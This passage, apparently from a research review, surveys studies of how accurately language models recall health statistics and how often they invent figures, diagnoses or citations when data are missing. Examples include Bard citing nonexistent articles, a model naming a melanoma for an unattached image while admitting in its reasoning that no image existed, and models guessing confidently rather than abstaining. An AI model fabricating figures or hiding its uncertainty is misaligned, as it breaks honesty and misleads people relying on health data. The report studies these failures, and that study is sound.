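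These percentages deserve little weight. The software labelled none of GPT-4's 100 replies as supported, although the questions came from the passages, so it probably missed support that was there. The paper reports no human check of the labels. Hasan also discloses that some scores from model judges were "synthetically generated" because a file was missing, so the paper's combined scores and model ranking are unusable.

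The four models' replies differed most on COVID-19, even though it is by far the best documented of the four diseases and models generally have more trouble with obscure facts. Hasan attributes this to pandemic information that kept changing, which left many conflicting versions in the training text.

Many websites give the share of US adults with diabetes, but few would give it for 45-year-old women who don't smoke and have a body mass index of 29. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know figures for such narrow groups, using ten US datasets. Four of them are health surveys, including NHANES and the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System.

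They asked in two ways. In one, the question was about a person, such as whether someone aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and the researchers read off the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no". In the other, they asked for the probability directly, and the model chose from bands five percentage points wide. The score for each task is

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{baseline}}},\ 0\right)$$

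where *D* is the distance from the survey's percentages and the baseline is an answer that needs almost no knowledge. For yes-or-no questions about groups defined by two to five characteristics, the baseline is the better of two answers: 50% for every group, or the same 0% or 100% for every group, whichever is closer to the overall share.

Suppose 10% of every group has a condition. The baseline answer of 0% is off by 10 points. A model that answers 15% is off by 5 points and scores 50. A model that answers 20% is off by 10 points and scores 0, the same as the baseline. A low score can therefore come from percentages that are only moderately wrong.

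Even so, the best open models averaged only 22 out of 100 for groups defined by one characteristic, and 17 for groups defined by several. When the researchers asked for the probability directly, the best averages rose to 41 and 33. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a subset of 63 tasks. But someone who knew only the overall share and gave it for every group would have averaged 46 on those tasks. Plečko and colleagues note that all the models would score close to zero if repeating the overall share were the baseline.

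The bands make the direct questions unfair for rare conditions. The lowest band, 0% to 5%, counts as an answer of 2.5%. If the true share is below 1.25%, that answer is further off than the baseline of 0%, so a model that picks the correct band still scores zero.

The models did best on data about crime, employment, education and the census, and less well on all four health surveys. This might be because public websites carry detailed tables for most of the better subjects, but Plečko and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the test questions and found none.

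### Choosing an answer and writing one

In *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), the UK Health Security Agency, which issues public health guidance, measured how much multiple choice helps a model. A language model wrote more than 8,000 questions from 687 government guidance documents, and each question had one correct option and six wrong ones. The researchers put 760 of these questions to 24 models, with and without the options, and did not let the models search. When there were no options, a language model judged each reply against the original guidance.

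| Model | Correct with options | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 41% |
| Phi-4 14B | 87% | 39% |

When given answer options, the three OpenAI models in the table scored higher than people without specialist training, who got 88% using a search engine for up to about two minutes per question. Every model scored lower in free text, by 17 to 63 percentage points. In free text, a model has to recall the answer instead of recognising it or ruling out the other options, and it can lose the point by adding advice that the guidance does not contain.

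Refusals make the drop look smaller for some models. GPT-4o's score fell by only 19 points, but it had refused about 12% of the multiple-choice questions, and Harris and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Excluding refusals, its multiple-choice score would have been 92% instead of 81%.

The questions are about guidance, such as when to give a treatment, so the size of the gap may differ for statistics, though its direction is likely to be the same. The models in Avnat and colleagues' study picked from a few ranges, and they would probably have done worse if asked to write a figure within 10% of the published one.

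ChatGPT-4 nevertheless scored higher in Zhu and colleagues' free-text test, at 76%, than GPT-4 did in Kahun's multiple-choice test, where it got 57% of the questions it answered right. Half of Zhu and colleagues' questions were about hypertension and diabetes, which are among the best-documented conditions in the United States, whereas Kahun's covered thousands of disorders and symptoms. The subject can evidently matter more than the format, and neither percentage is a general accuracy rate for health statistics.

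### Figures with a source attached

Recalled figures were no more accurate in replies that cited a source than in replies that did not. In 650 replies to the *WorldBench* questions, a model mentioned the World Bank, often as the source of its number. Moayeri and colleagues checked these replies against the World Bank's data and found an average error of 0.465. One figure was far from the World Bank's value for the year cited but within 4% of its value for the following year. Another was wrong by a factor of almost exactly ten.

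Counting repeats, ChatGPT-4 gave Zhu and colleagues 52 references and Bard gave 109. Only 27 of ChatGPT-4's references and 10 of Bard's contained the information needed to answer the question. All 20 of ChatGPT-4's distinct references were real, but nine of Bard's 65 did not exist, including an article in *Neurology* on the prevalence of ALS among Black Americans. The volume and issue cited for that article are real, but the page numbers are not, and its identifier leads to an unrelated paper.

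When Zhu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 documents containing the published figures, its accuracy rose to 89.5%, but about one reply in ten was still wrong or missing. This was a side experiment, and its questions may have differed slightly from those in the main test, because 89.5% is not a possible share of 42 replies. It fits 17 out of 19 or 34 out of 38.

Web search reduced errors in one study but did not improve scores in another. In *WorldBench*, a model from the company Cohere had an average error of 0.416 from memory and 0.231 when it could retrieve web pages. The gap between its errors for rich and poor countries fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again. A country's maternal mortality can be found on a web page, but the share of a narrow group with some condition may not be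 on any page. The five-point bands could also have kept some of those scores at zero.

A trial from economics gave the worst results. For the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the G7 economies from 2018 to 2025. The prompt named the source, the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. According to the blog Conversable Economist, ChatGPT was correct 34% of the time when the researchers repeated the prompt ten times in one conversation, and 17% of the time in ten separate conversations. When they gave ChatGPT the publication itself and asked five times, it was correct 14% of the time.

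The 34% presumably refers to single values, of which each table has 56, because no number of whole tables out of ten makes 34%. The blog does not give the version of ChatGPT, whether it searched the web or how close a value had to be to count as correct. The IMF revises growth rates from one issue to the next, so some of the wrong values may be genuine figures from an older issue, though this hardly excuses errors made when the latest issue was in the conversation. Five attempts in one conversation are also weak evidence that loading the document makes the values less accurate, especially as Zhu and colleagues found that supplying documents helped. But they asked for one figure at a time, while ChatGPT had to fill in 56 from a long report.

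Tebrake and colleagues describe the wrong values as "dangerously 'reasonable'". They are also promoting a remedy, the StatGPT tool named in the paper's title, which has the model write a database query instead of giving the figure itself. G7 growth rates are among the most widely published statistics in the world, so a lack of published data is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's errors on them.

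## How often do models invent an answer when the evidence has been removed or never existed?

No published study seems to have asked current models for health statistics known to be missing and counted how many they invented. Researchers have instead removed an image, an answer option or a fact in a document, or asked about diseases, indices and microbes that do not exist. The rates of invented answers in these tests range from under 1% to 92%, and in most of the tests the invented answer was not a number.

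Clinical trial reports would suit a direct test, because they may not include the numbers people need to combine the results of several trials, such as how many patients in each group had a given outcome. *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (2024) examines how accurately models extract such numbers from trial reports. But no study seems to have published how often models invent numbers for outcomes that a report leaves out.

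### Findings published after a model's training

The closest test, *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026), uses real health research and a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It draws on 2,131 papers that first appeared between July and September 2026, after the model's training data ended. All of them analyse existing data, such as the US survey NHANES. Li and colleagues turned each paper into a neutral question and asked the model, without any tools, to predict the effect's direction, statistical significance and size, and to state whether it already knew the finding.

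GPT-6 Sol marked 1,814 of the findings (85%) as unknown and the other 317 as uncertain, but it still supplied numbers. Li and colleagues could compare its guess with the paper's 95% confidence interval for 1,090 of the findings marked unknown, and 51% of those guesses fell inside the interval.

These numbers are closer to labelled estimates, because the task required a number whether or not the model knew the finding, and the same reply includes an admission that the model does not know. Their frequency is therefore not a fabrication rate. A program that kept the number but dropped the admission would turn each estimate into an invented figure.

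Counting a guess as correct when it falls inside the interval is also a loose standard. One of the papers found that for each standard-deviation rise in blood magnesium, the odds of depressive symptoms were 0.92 times as high, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.03. Guesses of 0.85 and 1.00 would both pass, although 0.85 would mean that higher magnesium is linked to less depression and 1.00 would mean there is no link. Most of the 2,131 papers report associations like this one, and ratios in health research tend to lie fairly near 1. A prevalence can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so a model would probably do worse at guessing the anaemia rate in a province where nobody has measured it.

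GPT-6 Sol predicted a significant effect for 63 of 104 papers that found no effect. This bias toward positive findings matches that of journals, which publish them more readily than null ones. Figures invented with the same bias would look normal to anyone who knows the literature, which makes them harder to catch.

Li and colleagues also gave 25 longer tasks to eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They chose the tasks partly because GPT-6 Sol had failed to guess the findings. When the models had no data and were told to predict every requested value, they matched the papers on 24% to 51% of tasks. When they could download and analyse the data, their pass rates rose by 47 percentage points on average.

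In one of the runs with data access, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna could not get the US death records for a question about deaths after medical procedures. It entered "undetermined" and explained that it could not report the figures "without inventing values". This is the reply one would want when a health statistic is missing, but the benchmark counts it as a failure. This is partly fair because the records were public and a more persistent search might have found them. But a wild guess would have scored no worse, and Kalai and colleagues criticize this incentive to guess.

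### Documents that lack the answer

A user might ask for an anaemia figure from a ministry report that has none. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested this kind of question on a very large scale, though not with medical documents. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with made-up entities and facts and used templates to turn it into documents. Because every fact was known in advance, software could mark the answers without a model judge.

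Some questions were about entities that appear in none of the documents. Others were about a detail that a particular document lacks, which better matches the ministry's report. The fabrication rate is the share of both kinds of question that a model got wrong by not recognising that the answer was absent. Roig ran 35 open models at four temperatures, with documents totalling 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 English words), 128,000 tokens or 200,000 tokens.

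| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.3% | 85.8% | Not tested |

These are each model's lowest rates at any temperature, so a typical run would be somewhat worse. At 32,000 tokens, the median model invented an answer to about 26% of the questions, and 20 of the 35 models did so for more than a quarter. (The paper's text gives 17, but its table shows 20.)

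Models usually invented more answers when they were given more text. GLM 4.6 was among the better models at 32,000 tokens but made up most of its answers at 200,000. A national health report with annexes can easily exceed the shortest length tested, so a model that seems reliable on a ten-page summary may not be on the full report.

A model's accuracy at finding facts was a poor predictor of how often it invented answers. At the temperature where its overall accuracy was highest, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions whose answer was in a single document, but it invented answers to 53% of those with no answer. Larger models did not always invent fewer answers either. The lowest rates of invented answers for the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were 40%, 50% and 27%, respectively.

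Roig's headline rates combine answers of every kind, so they do not show whether models invent numbers more often than names or dates. The test also left out the commercial models that most people use, and several of the model families it covered now have newer versions, such as GLM 5.3.

Giving a model facts in a more orderly form does not remove the problem. In *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026), a model answered general questions by choosing items from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and could reply "unknown". On three sets of test questions, 46% to 63% of the answers were wrong and 6% to 23% were abstentions. The model saw only part of the full graph, so the right item could be missing, but the error rates also count wrong choices made when it was present. They are therefore an upper limit on how often the model invented an answer because facts were missing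 in that test, and the true rate is probably well below it.

### An X-ray that nobody attached

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole without supplying an image, though the prompt said one was attached. The models had to fill in a form that included fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning, and they could leave the diagnosis empty. Twelve versions of the prompt gave the user's age, race and sex, as in "I am a 65-year-old white man," and one version had no personal profile. Vohra ran each version 100 times for each image type and model, which produced 11,700 replies.

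*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), an article from Vohra's university, reports that the three models invented a diagnosis in an average of 18% of cases. Vohra's detailed results imply that the rates varied widely, from about 48% for GPT-5.4 to 4% for Claude and 0.5% for Gemini.

Claude invented a diagnosis in about 160 of its 3,900 replies (4%), but 94 of those were melanomas from a single prompt, the one about the 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole". When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude left the diagnosis empty in all 100 replies. The same change made little difference to GPT-5.4, whose most common invented diagnosis went from 62 replies in 100 to 65 with the profile Vohra used for it. A test of health statistics that used only one wording could easily miss or exaggerate a weakness like Claude's.

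GPT-5.4 was far more likely to invent a disease when it was given personal details. It named one in 11% of the X-ray replies and 19% of the skin replies without a profile, and about half the time with one, although age, race and sex can't show what is on a missing image. A detailed question about a missing statistic, with a province, an age group and a year, might also draw more inventions than a vague one, but this has not been tested.

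The details also affected which disease the model named. GPT-5.4 gave sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77 of 100 X-ray replies to a 32-year-old Black man. Vohra acknowledges that such patterns might reflect real differences in who gets a disease as well as bias. But real differences can hardly justify 77 in 100, since Sapio reports that fewer than 200,000 people in the United States have sarcoidosis at any given time. GPT-5.4 seems to have replaced the missing evidence with a disease that textbooks associate with the profile, much as a model might replace a missing prevalence with a figure typical of the region.

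In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that there was no image but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. A person reading the reasoning would count these replies as abstentions, but a hospital program reading only the diagnosis field would record a melanoma. The same could happen with a spreadsheet of health statistics if a model puts a number in the cell and the warning in a notes column that isn't imported.

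Vohra took the prompt's opening from *MIRAGE* (2026), a study by Mohammad Asadi and colleagues. By Vohra's account, *MIRAGE* found that leading models described missing images more than 60% of the time. Two of Vohra's three models did far better, but Vohra cautions against comparing the rates. The improvement may come from the form, which lets a model leave the diagnosis empty, as well as from newer models. In *MIRAGE*, the diagnoses that Gemini 3 Pro gave without an image were strongly skewed towards urgent conditions, such as heart attacks and cancers. If invented death rates were skewed the same way, they would tend to be too high.

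### An exam question without its right answer

Rates are much higher on multiple-choice questions. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked five models to choose an option and state their confidence. They counted any other choice as a hallucination.

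| Model | Abstained | Chose a wrong option | Chose a wrong option with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 84.4% | 82.8% |

(For Llama 3, the paper gives 79.8% wrong choices and calls GPT-5's rate the highest. But the paper defines the rate as everything that is not an abstention, which gives 84.4%, and 79.8% would be lower than the share of confident wrong choices alone.)

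As in Abstain-QA, removing the correct option imitates missing data poorly, and here the option that counts as abstaining is usually false as well. If a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy and vitamin C is no longer on the list, a model that answered the original question correctly has to choose between a wrong vitamin and a false statement about the question. GPT-5 answered 83% of the original questions correctly, so it must have had only false options to choose from most of the time. "None of the above" would have been a fairer option.

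GPT-5 also looks better than GPT-4o when confidence is taken into account. It chose a medical option more often, but only about 23% of its wrong choices came with a confidence above 80%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% on the altered ones. A user who saw only the answer letter would not see this lower confidence.

### Diseases, tests and microbes that do not exist

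A research team led by a Dr Thunström made up an eye disease called bixonimania. The team uploaded blog posts about it in March 2024 and two preprints in late April and early May. On 27 April, the chatbot Perplexity put the disease's prevalence at one in 90,000, according to The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026), which cites the journal *Nature*. This is a health statistic for a disease that nobody has, but it is a single anecdote. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, so the number may have come from one of the planted texts.

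In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, which physicians checked, and put one invented detail in each: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. They gave the cases to six models under three conditions (default settings, a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, and temperature zero) and collected 5,400 replies. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

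| Setting | Average of six models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 66% | 53% |
| Cautionary prompt | 44% | 23% |

Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, and models hallucinated slightly more on shorter cases. Omar and colleagues give a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods". GPT-4o's 23% is below that range, so the range must exclude replies to the cautionary prompt.

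The prompt cut the rate at which GPT-4o accepted invented details by more than half. Evidently, GPT-4o could recognise many of the inventions it had accepted by default. But because every case contained an invented detail, the study cannot show whether the same prompt also makes a model doubt real test results.

The 66% also measures how often models accept a false detail that the user states as fact, which is a different failing from inventing a figure. The model has some reason to accept it, since a doctor who reports a test result is normally telling the truth. The equivalent for health statistics would be a user who writes that the "2024 National Haemoglobin Census" found a sharp rise in anaemia and asks what the ministry should do. A model that responds by recommending iron supplements has accepted a made-up census but has not invented a prevalence, although it might if the user asked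 for one.

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses more varied traps. Its 4,695 samples cover 14 types, including invented drugs, fictitious trials and outdated guidelines. Some samples are patient conversations that contain misleading content. Others pair a real case report with a question that cannot be answered from it, which is closer to the problem of a missing health statistic. One of these questions asks for the "CRHI" of a patient's tumour, an index that does not exist. Sixty physicians reviewed the samples and the grading criteria.

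Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest hallucination rate of six models, at 29.1%. But this rate is the share of grading criteria that the replies failed, not the share of replies that invented something. The CRHI question has three criteria: the reply must not treat the index as standard, must not invent values or uses for it, and must discuss the patient's kidney function. A reply that meets the first two criteria but omits kidney function has a hallucination rate of 33%, even though it invents nothing.

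On the case reports alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 32.3%, followed by Claude at 34.6% and DeepSeek-R1 at 36.0%. GPT-4.1 reached 53.3% and Qwen3-235B 62.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the traps, and DeepSeek-R1 graded all the replies, including its own. Either role could have lowered that model's rate, so the small differences between the three lowest rates mean little.

The widest range of results comes from a test with made-up bacteria. For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) composed 200 false names. Some were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and others looked Latin, such as "Solispira lumina". The rest combined a real genus or species name with an invented word, as in "Mycobacterium ferrum". The researchers asked 57 models to rate how much is known about each species,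 from limited to extensive, and to reply "NA" if the name was not real or there was no information. They counted any rating as a hallucination.

Of 11,399 replies, 33.6% were hallucinations. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano rated one name in 200 (0.5%), GPT-5 rated 2.5%, Grok 4 rated 4% and Llama 3.2 3B rated 92%. None of the answers were numbers, and rating a false species as "limited" is a milder error than supplying its growth temperature, because the rating at least conveys that little is known.

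Part of gpt-5-nano's success may come from a general tendency to reply "NA". When Münch and colleagues gave the models real species, gpt-5-nano replied "NA" about twice as often as most others. That reply can be reasonable for an obscure species if the model has no information about it.

Llama 3 8B, a weak model, still rated most of the false names when it was allowed to abstain. It rated 98% of them with the shortest prompt, which did not mention unreal species, and 97.5% with a longer prompt that did. The rate fell to 74% with the longest prompt, which also defined each rating by criteria such as the number of articles and genomes. Larger models such as GPT-4 made almost no errors with any of the three prompts.

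### Why the rates differ so widely

GPT-5 gave a definite answer for 2.5% of the made-up bacteria and for 80.8% of the exam questions with no right option. Qwen3-235B, at the temperature setting where it did best, invented answers to about 20% of Roig's questions on short documents, and it failed 62% of the criteria for Lu and colleagues' case reports. Since each comparison is between two results from the same model, most of the gap must come from the tests.

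Prompts differ in how they describe the missing evidence. Münch and colleagues warned the models that a name might not be real, Omar and colleagues presented the invented detail as fact, and Vohra's prompt stated that a missing image was there. Some prompts in working software leave even less room to abstain. *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes a system that asks a model for the prevalence and mortality of a diagnosis in a region, with the instruction "If there is no information in the provided data, please use your knowledge." A model that admitted to having no figure would be disobeying that instruction, so even a careful model could invent missing statistics very often.

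The scoring rules count different things as inventions, from naming a disease to failing to mention kidney function. In Vohra's test, Claude's figure for the man with the mole is 94 under a stricter rule that counts any diagnosis in the form as an invention, and 32 under a lenient rule that accepts an acknowledgement in the reasoning.

An average also depends on which models are in it. The 33.6% for bacteria covers everything from GPT-5 to models small enough to run on a laptop, and would be much lower without the smallest ones. Temperature makes little difference. Omar and colleagues found that it had no significant effect. In Roig's test, temperature zero gave the lowest rate of invention in 42 of 90 comparisons and one of the three higher temperatures did in the other 48, so no setting was reliably best. Changing the temperature rarely moved a model's overall accuracy by more than 3 percentage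 points, while the best and worst models were over 70 points apart.

Questions about missing health statistics may be harder for models than some of these tests and easier than others. "Amber Field" is an odd name for a bacterium, which hints that it is invented, whereas a question about a real province gives no such clue. But Lu and colleagues and Omar and colleagues both designed their questions to mislead, which ordinary users seldom do. Even on a single test, rates for leading 2026 models ranged from under 1% (Gemini) to nearly 50% (GPT-5.4), and neither figure comes from a question about a statistic.

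The table orders the tests by how closely they resemble a request for a missing health statistic. Tests that call for numerical answers about health come first, followed by tests in which the source lacks the answer. The order of the rest is a matter of judgement.

| Test | What was missing | Questions and models | Counted as an invention | Was the answer a number? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
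| Li and colleagues | Health findings not yet published when training ended | 2,131 questions, GPT-6 Sol | Nothing, because the task asked for a guess | Yes | None (49% of guesses on unknown findings fell outside the paper's interval) |
| Roig | Entities or details absent from supplied documents | 35 open models, non-medical documents | Failing to recognise that the answer is absent | Not reported separately | 1.2% to 78% at the shortest length |
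| Lu and colleagues, case reports | Answers absent from a case report, some about invented entities | Six models, part of a set of 4,695 samples | Each failed grading criterion | Seldom | 32% to 62% |
| Vohra | A medical image | 11,700 replies, three models | A disease in the diagnosis field | No | About 0.5%, 4% and 48% |
| Münch and colleagues | Bacteria that do not exist | 200 names, 57 models | Any rating other than "NA" | No | 0.5% to 92% |
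| Omar and colleagues | A test, sign or condition that does not exist | 300 cases, six models | Elaborating on the invented detail | No | 66% on average, 44% with a cautionary prompt |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | The correct option | 500 exam questions, five models | Choosing any medical option | No, an option letter | 62% to 84% |
| Sawczyn and colleagues | Sometimes the right item in a knowledge graph | Three sets of general questions | Any wrong answer | No, an item from the graph | 46% to 63% |

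## Which models admit that they lack the data?

Nobody seems to have ranked models by how often they admit that a health statistic is missing. The closest public ranking is AA-Omniscience. Its questions all have published answers, but models often don't know them. When a model answers from memory, a figure it never learned is much like a figure that nobody measured, since neither is in its training text. A model that invents an answer when it doesn't know the published one may well invent unmeasured figures too.

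### Facts a model never learned

AA-Omniscience began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from published sources, and used results from leading models to keep the set difficult. The models answer without search or documents. They are told to say when they don't know an answer, because that is better than getting it wrong. Ordinary users rarely add such an instruction, so models may guess more often in everyday use.

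Some questions have numerical answers, such as one that asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is wrong. If the model replies that it can't be certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, meaning they gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

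Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) drops questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% of its non-correct replies.

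These scores can be converted into shares of all replies. Fable got 68% right and scored 46, so it got 22% wrong. That 22% is about 69% of the 32% of questions it failed to get right. For a model with a known score *s* and hallucination rate *h*, both written as fractions, the share of correct answers is

$$c = \frac{s + h}{1 + h}$$

With *s* = 0.54 and *h* = 0.11, Carbon's accuracy comes to about 59%. Argon's score is outside the top three, so it is at most 46, and its accuracy can't be much above 49%.

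| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
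| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026, new set | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026, new set | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026, new set | At most 49% | 2% to 4% | At least 49% | 4% |

Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable but gives just over a fifth as many wrong answers. Someone asking about well-documented figures might prefer Fable, but Carbon looks safer for figures that may not exist, because when it lacks an answer, it usually responds that it doesn't have one or gives a partial answer.

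The September results are useful because Jackson and colleagues' ranking still had 6,000 questions, as at launch. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic nearly doubled its best model's accuracy and cut the share of wrong answers from 31% to 24%. The hallucination rate nevertheless rose from 48% to 73%, because abstentions and partial answers fell from a third of replies to a tenth. Some of that rise may be harmless, since the rate can go up when a model learns more answers. But a user who asks Claude Fable 5.1 for something outside its memory is more likely to get a wrong answer than an admission that it lacks the answer.

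The ranking of developers has also changed. At launch, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues described Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate as less than a third of those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would put Gemini 2.5 Pro above 78%. (Their launch article gives Haiku's rate as both 26% and 28%, but only 26% fits that comparison.) A year later, two Gemini models had the lowest rates. A developer's reputation for cautious models is therefore a poor guide once its next generation of models is out.

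A model's size explains its accuracy better than it explains how often the model abstains. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models knew more but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model with only a billion parameters can't know many of these answers, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question, which is safe but would give a user few figures.

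The overall ranking can also differ from the ranking for health. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led overall, but Grok 4 was the best model on health questions. Artificial Analysis displays current health results as colours, from green for the best model to red for the worst, so readers can see only how models compare with each other. Outsiders can't calculate reliable health scores from the public questions either, because the sample is too small for results by domain, according to Jackson and colleagues. Many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so even a good health score would be weak evidence of how a model handles figures for a low-income country.

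In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis now gives AA-Omniscience a 15% weight in its overall ranking of models, a change since the benchmark's launch. Accuracy accounts for 10 of those percentage points and a low hallucination rate for the other 5. This may encourage developers to train models to abstain, which most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined did not reward.

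Under this formula, a model can lose points by learning more, because its hallucination rate can rise. If Fable learned the answers to 100 of the roughly 300 questions on which it had abstained or been partly correct, and its other replies stayed the same, its contribution to the overall ranking would drop from about 8.4 points to 8.3.

### Unanswerable questions and reasoning models

AbstentionBench is a better match for missing data because it contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Kirichenko and colleagues drew them from 20 datasets and tested 20 models, the newest from early 2025. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

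Results depended heavily on the dataset. Models abstained on nearly all questions in one set about things nobody knows, but almost never on MediQ, a medical set in which patient details are missing. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model was consistently ahead. OpenAI's o1, for example, beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, but not overall.

More accurate models were not reliably more likely to abstain. They tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed after their training data ended, much as WHO's total for excess deaths in the pandemic did, but more on school mathematics problems with necessary facts removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that size made almost no difference to abstention averaged across datasets.

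AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were made from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was made from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it is supposed to help most. The reasoning models often made up the missing details and then solved the completed problem.

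Raising the reasoning limit for s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of unanswerable mathematics questions and fell on another. The models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite answer.

Tülu 3, an open family of models, offers a clue about why models guess because its developers released versions from successive stages of training. The early stages, in which the model learns from example replies and from preferences between replies, raised abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewards answers that software can verify as correct, lowered it. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that rewarding only correct answers teaches models to guess, and it is more direct evidence than their survey of tests because it compares the same model before and after such training. A stricter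 experiment would repeat the last stage with a penalty for wrong answers to see whether abstention recovers.

Questions whose background lacks a necessary detail were an exception. Abstention on them fell sharply in the first stage, possibly because the training examples included few such questions. In AbstentionBench, they are the closest match to asking for an anaemia figure that a ministry report doesn't contain, so the result is discouraging for people who upload documents.

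Later models show that a reasoning model can also abstain. OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are both reasoning models, but only the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained often on SimpleQA. Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon got their low hallucination rates at a high reasoning setting. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways. Kirichenko and colleagues' result probably reflects what developers rewarded in early 2025 rather than a fixed drawback of reasoning.

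### Medical questions with a key fact removed

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested when language models abstain from answering multiple-choice medical questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to identify the fact most needed to answer each question correctly and to rewrite the question without it. They also added an option to abstain, in a random position. The models answered both the original and the altered questions.

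The table covers 700 questions from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. The models were given no worked examples and were told to reason step by step.

| Model | Abstained with nothing removed | Abstained with the key fact removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Phi-4 | 2.3% | 7.6% |
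| Qwen3 8B | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.0% | 33.7% |
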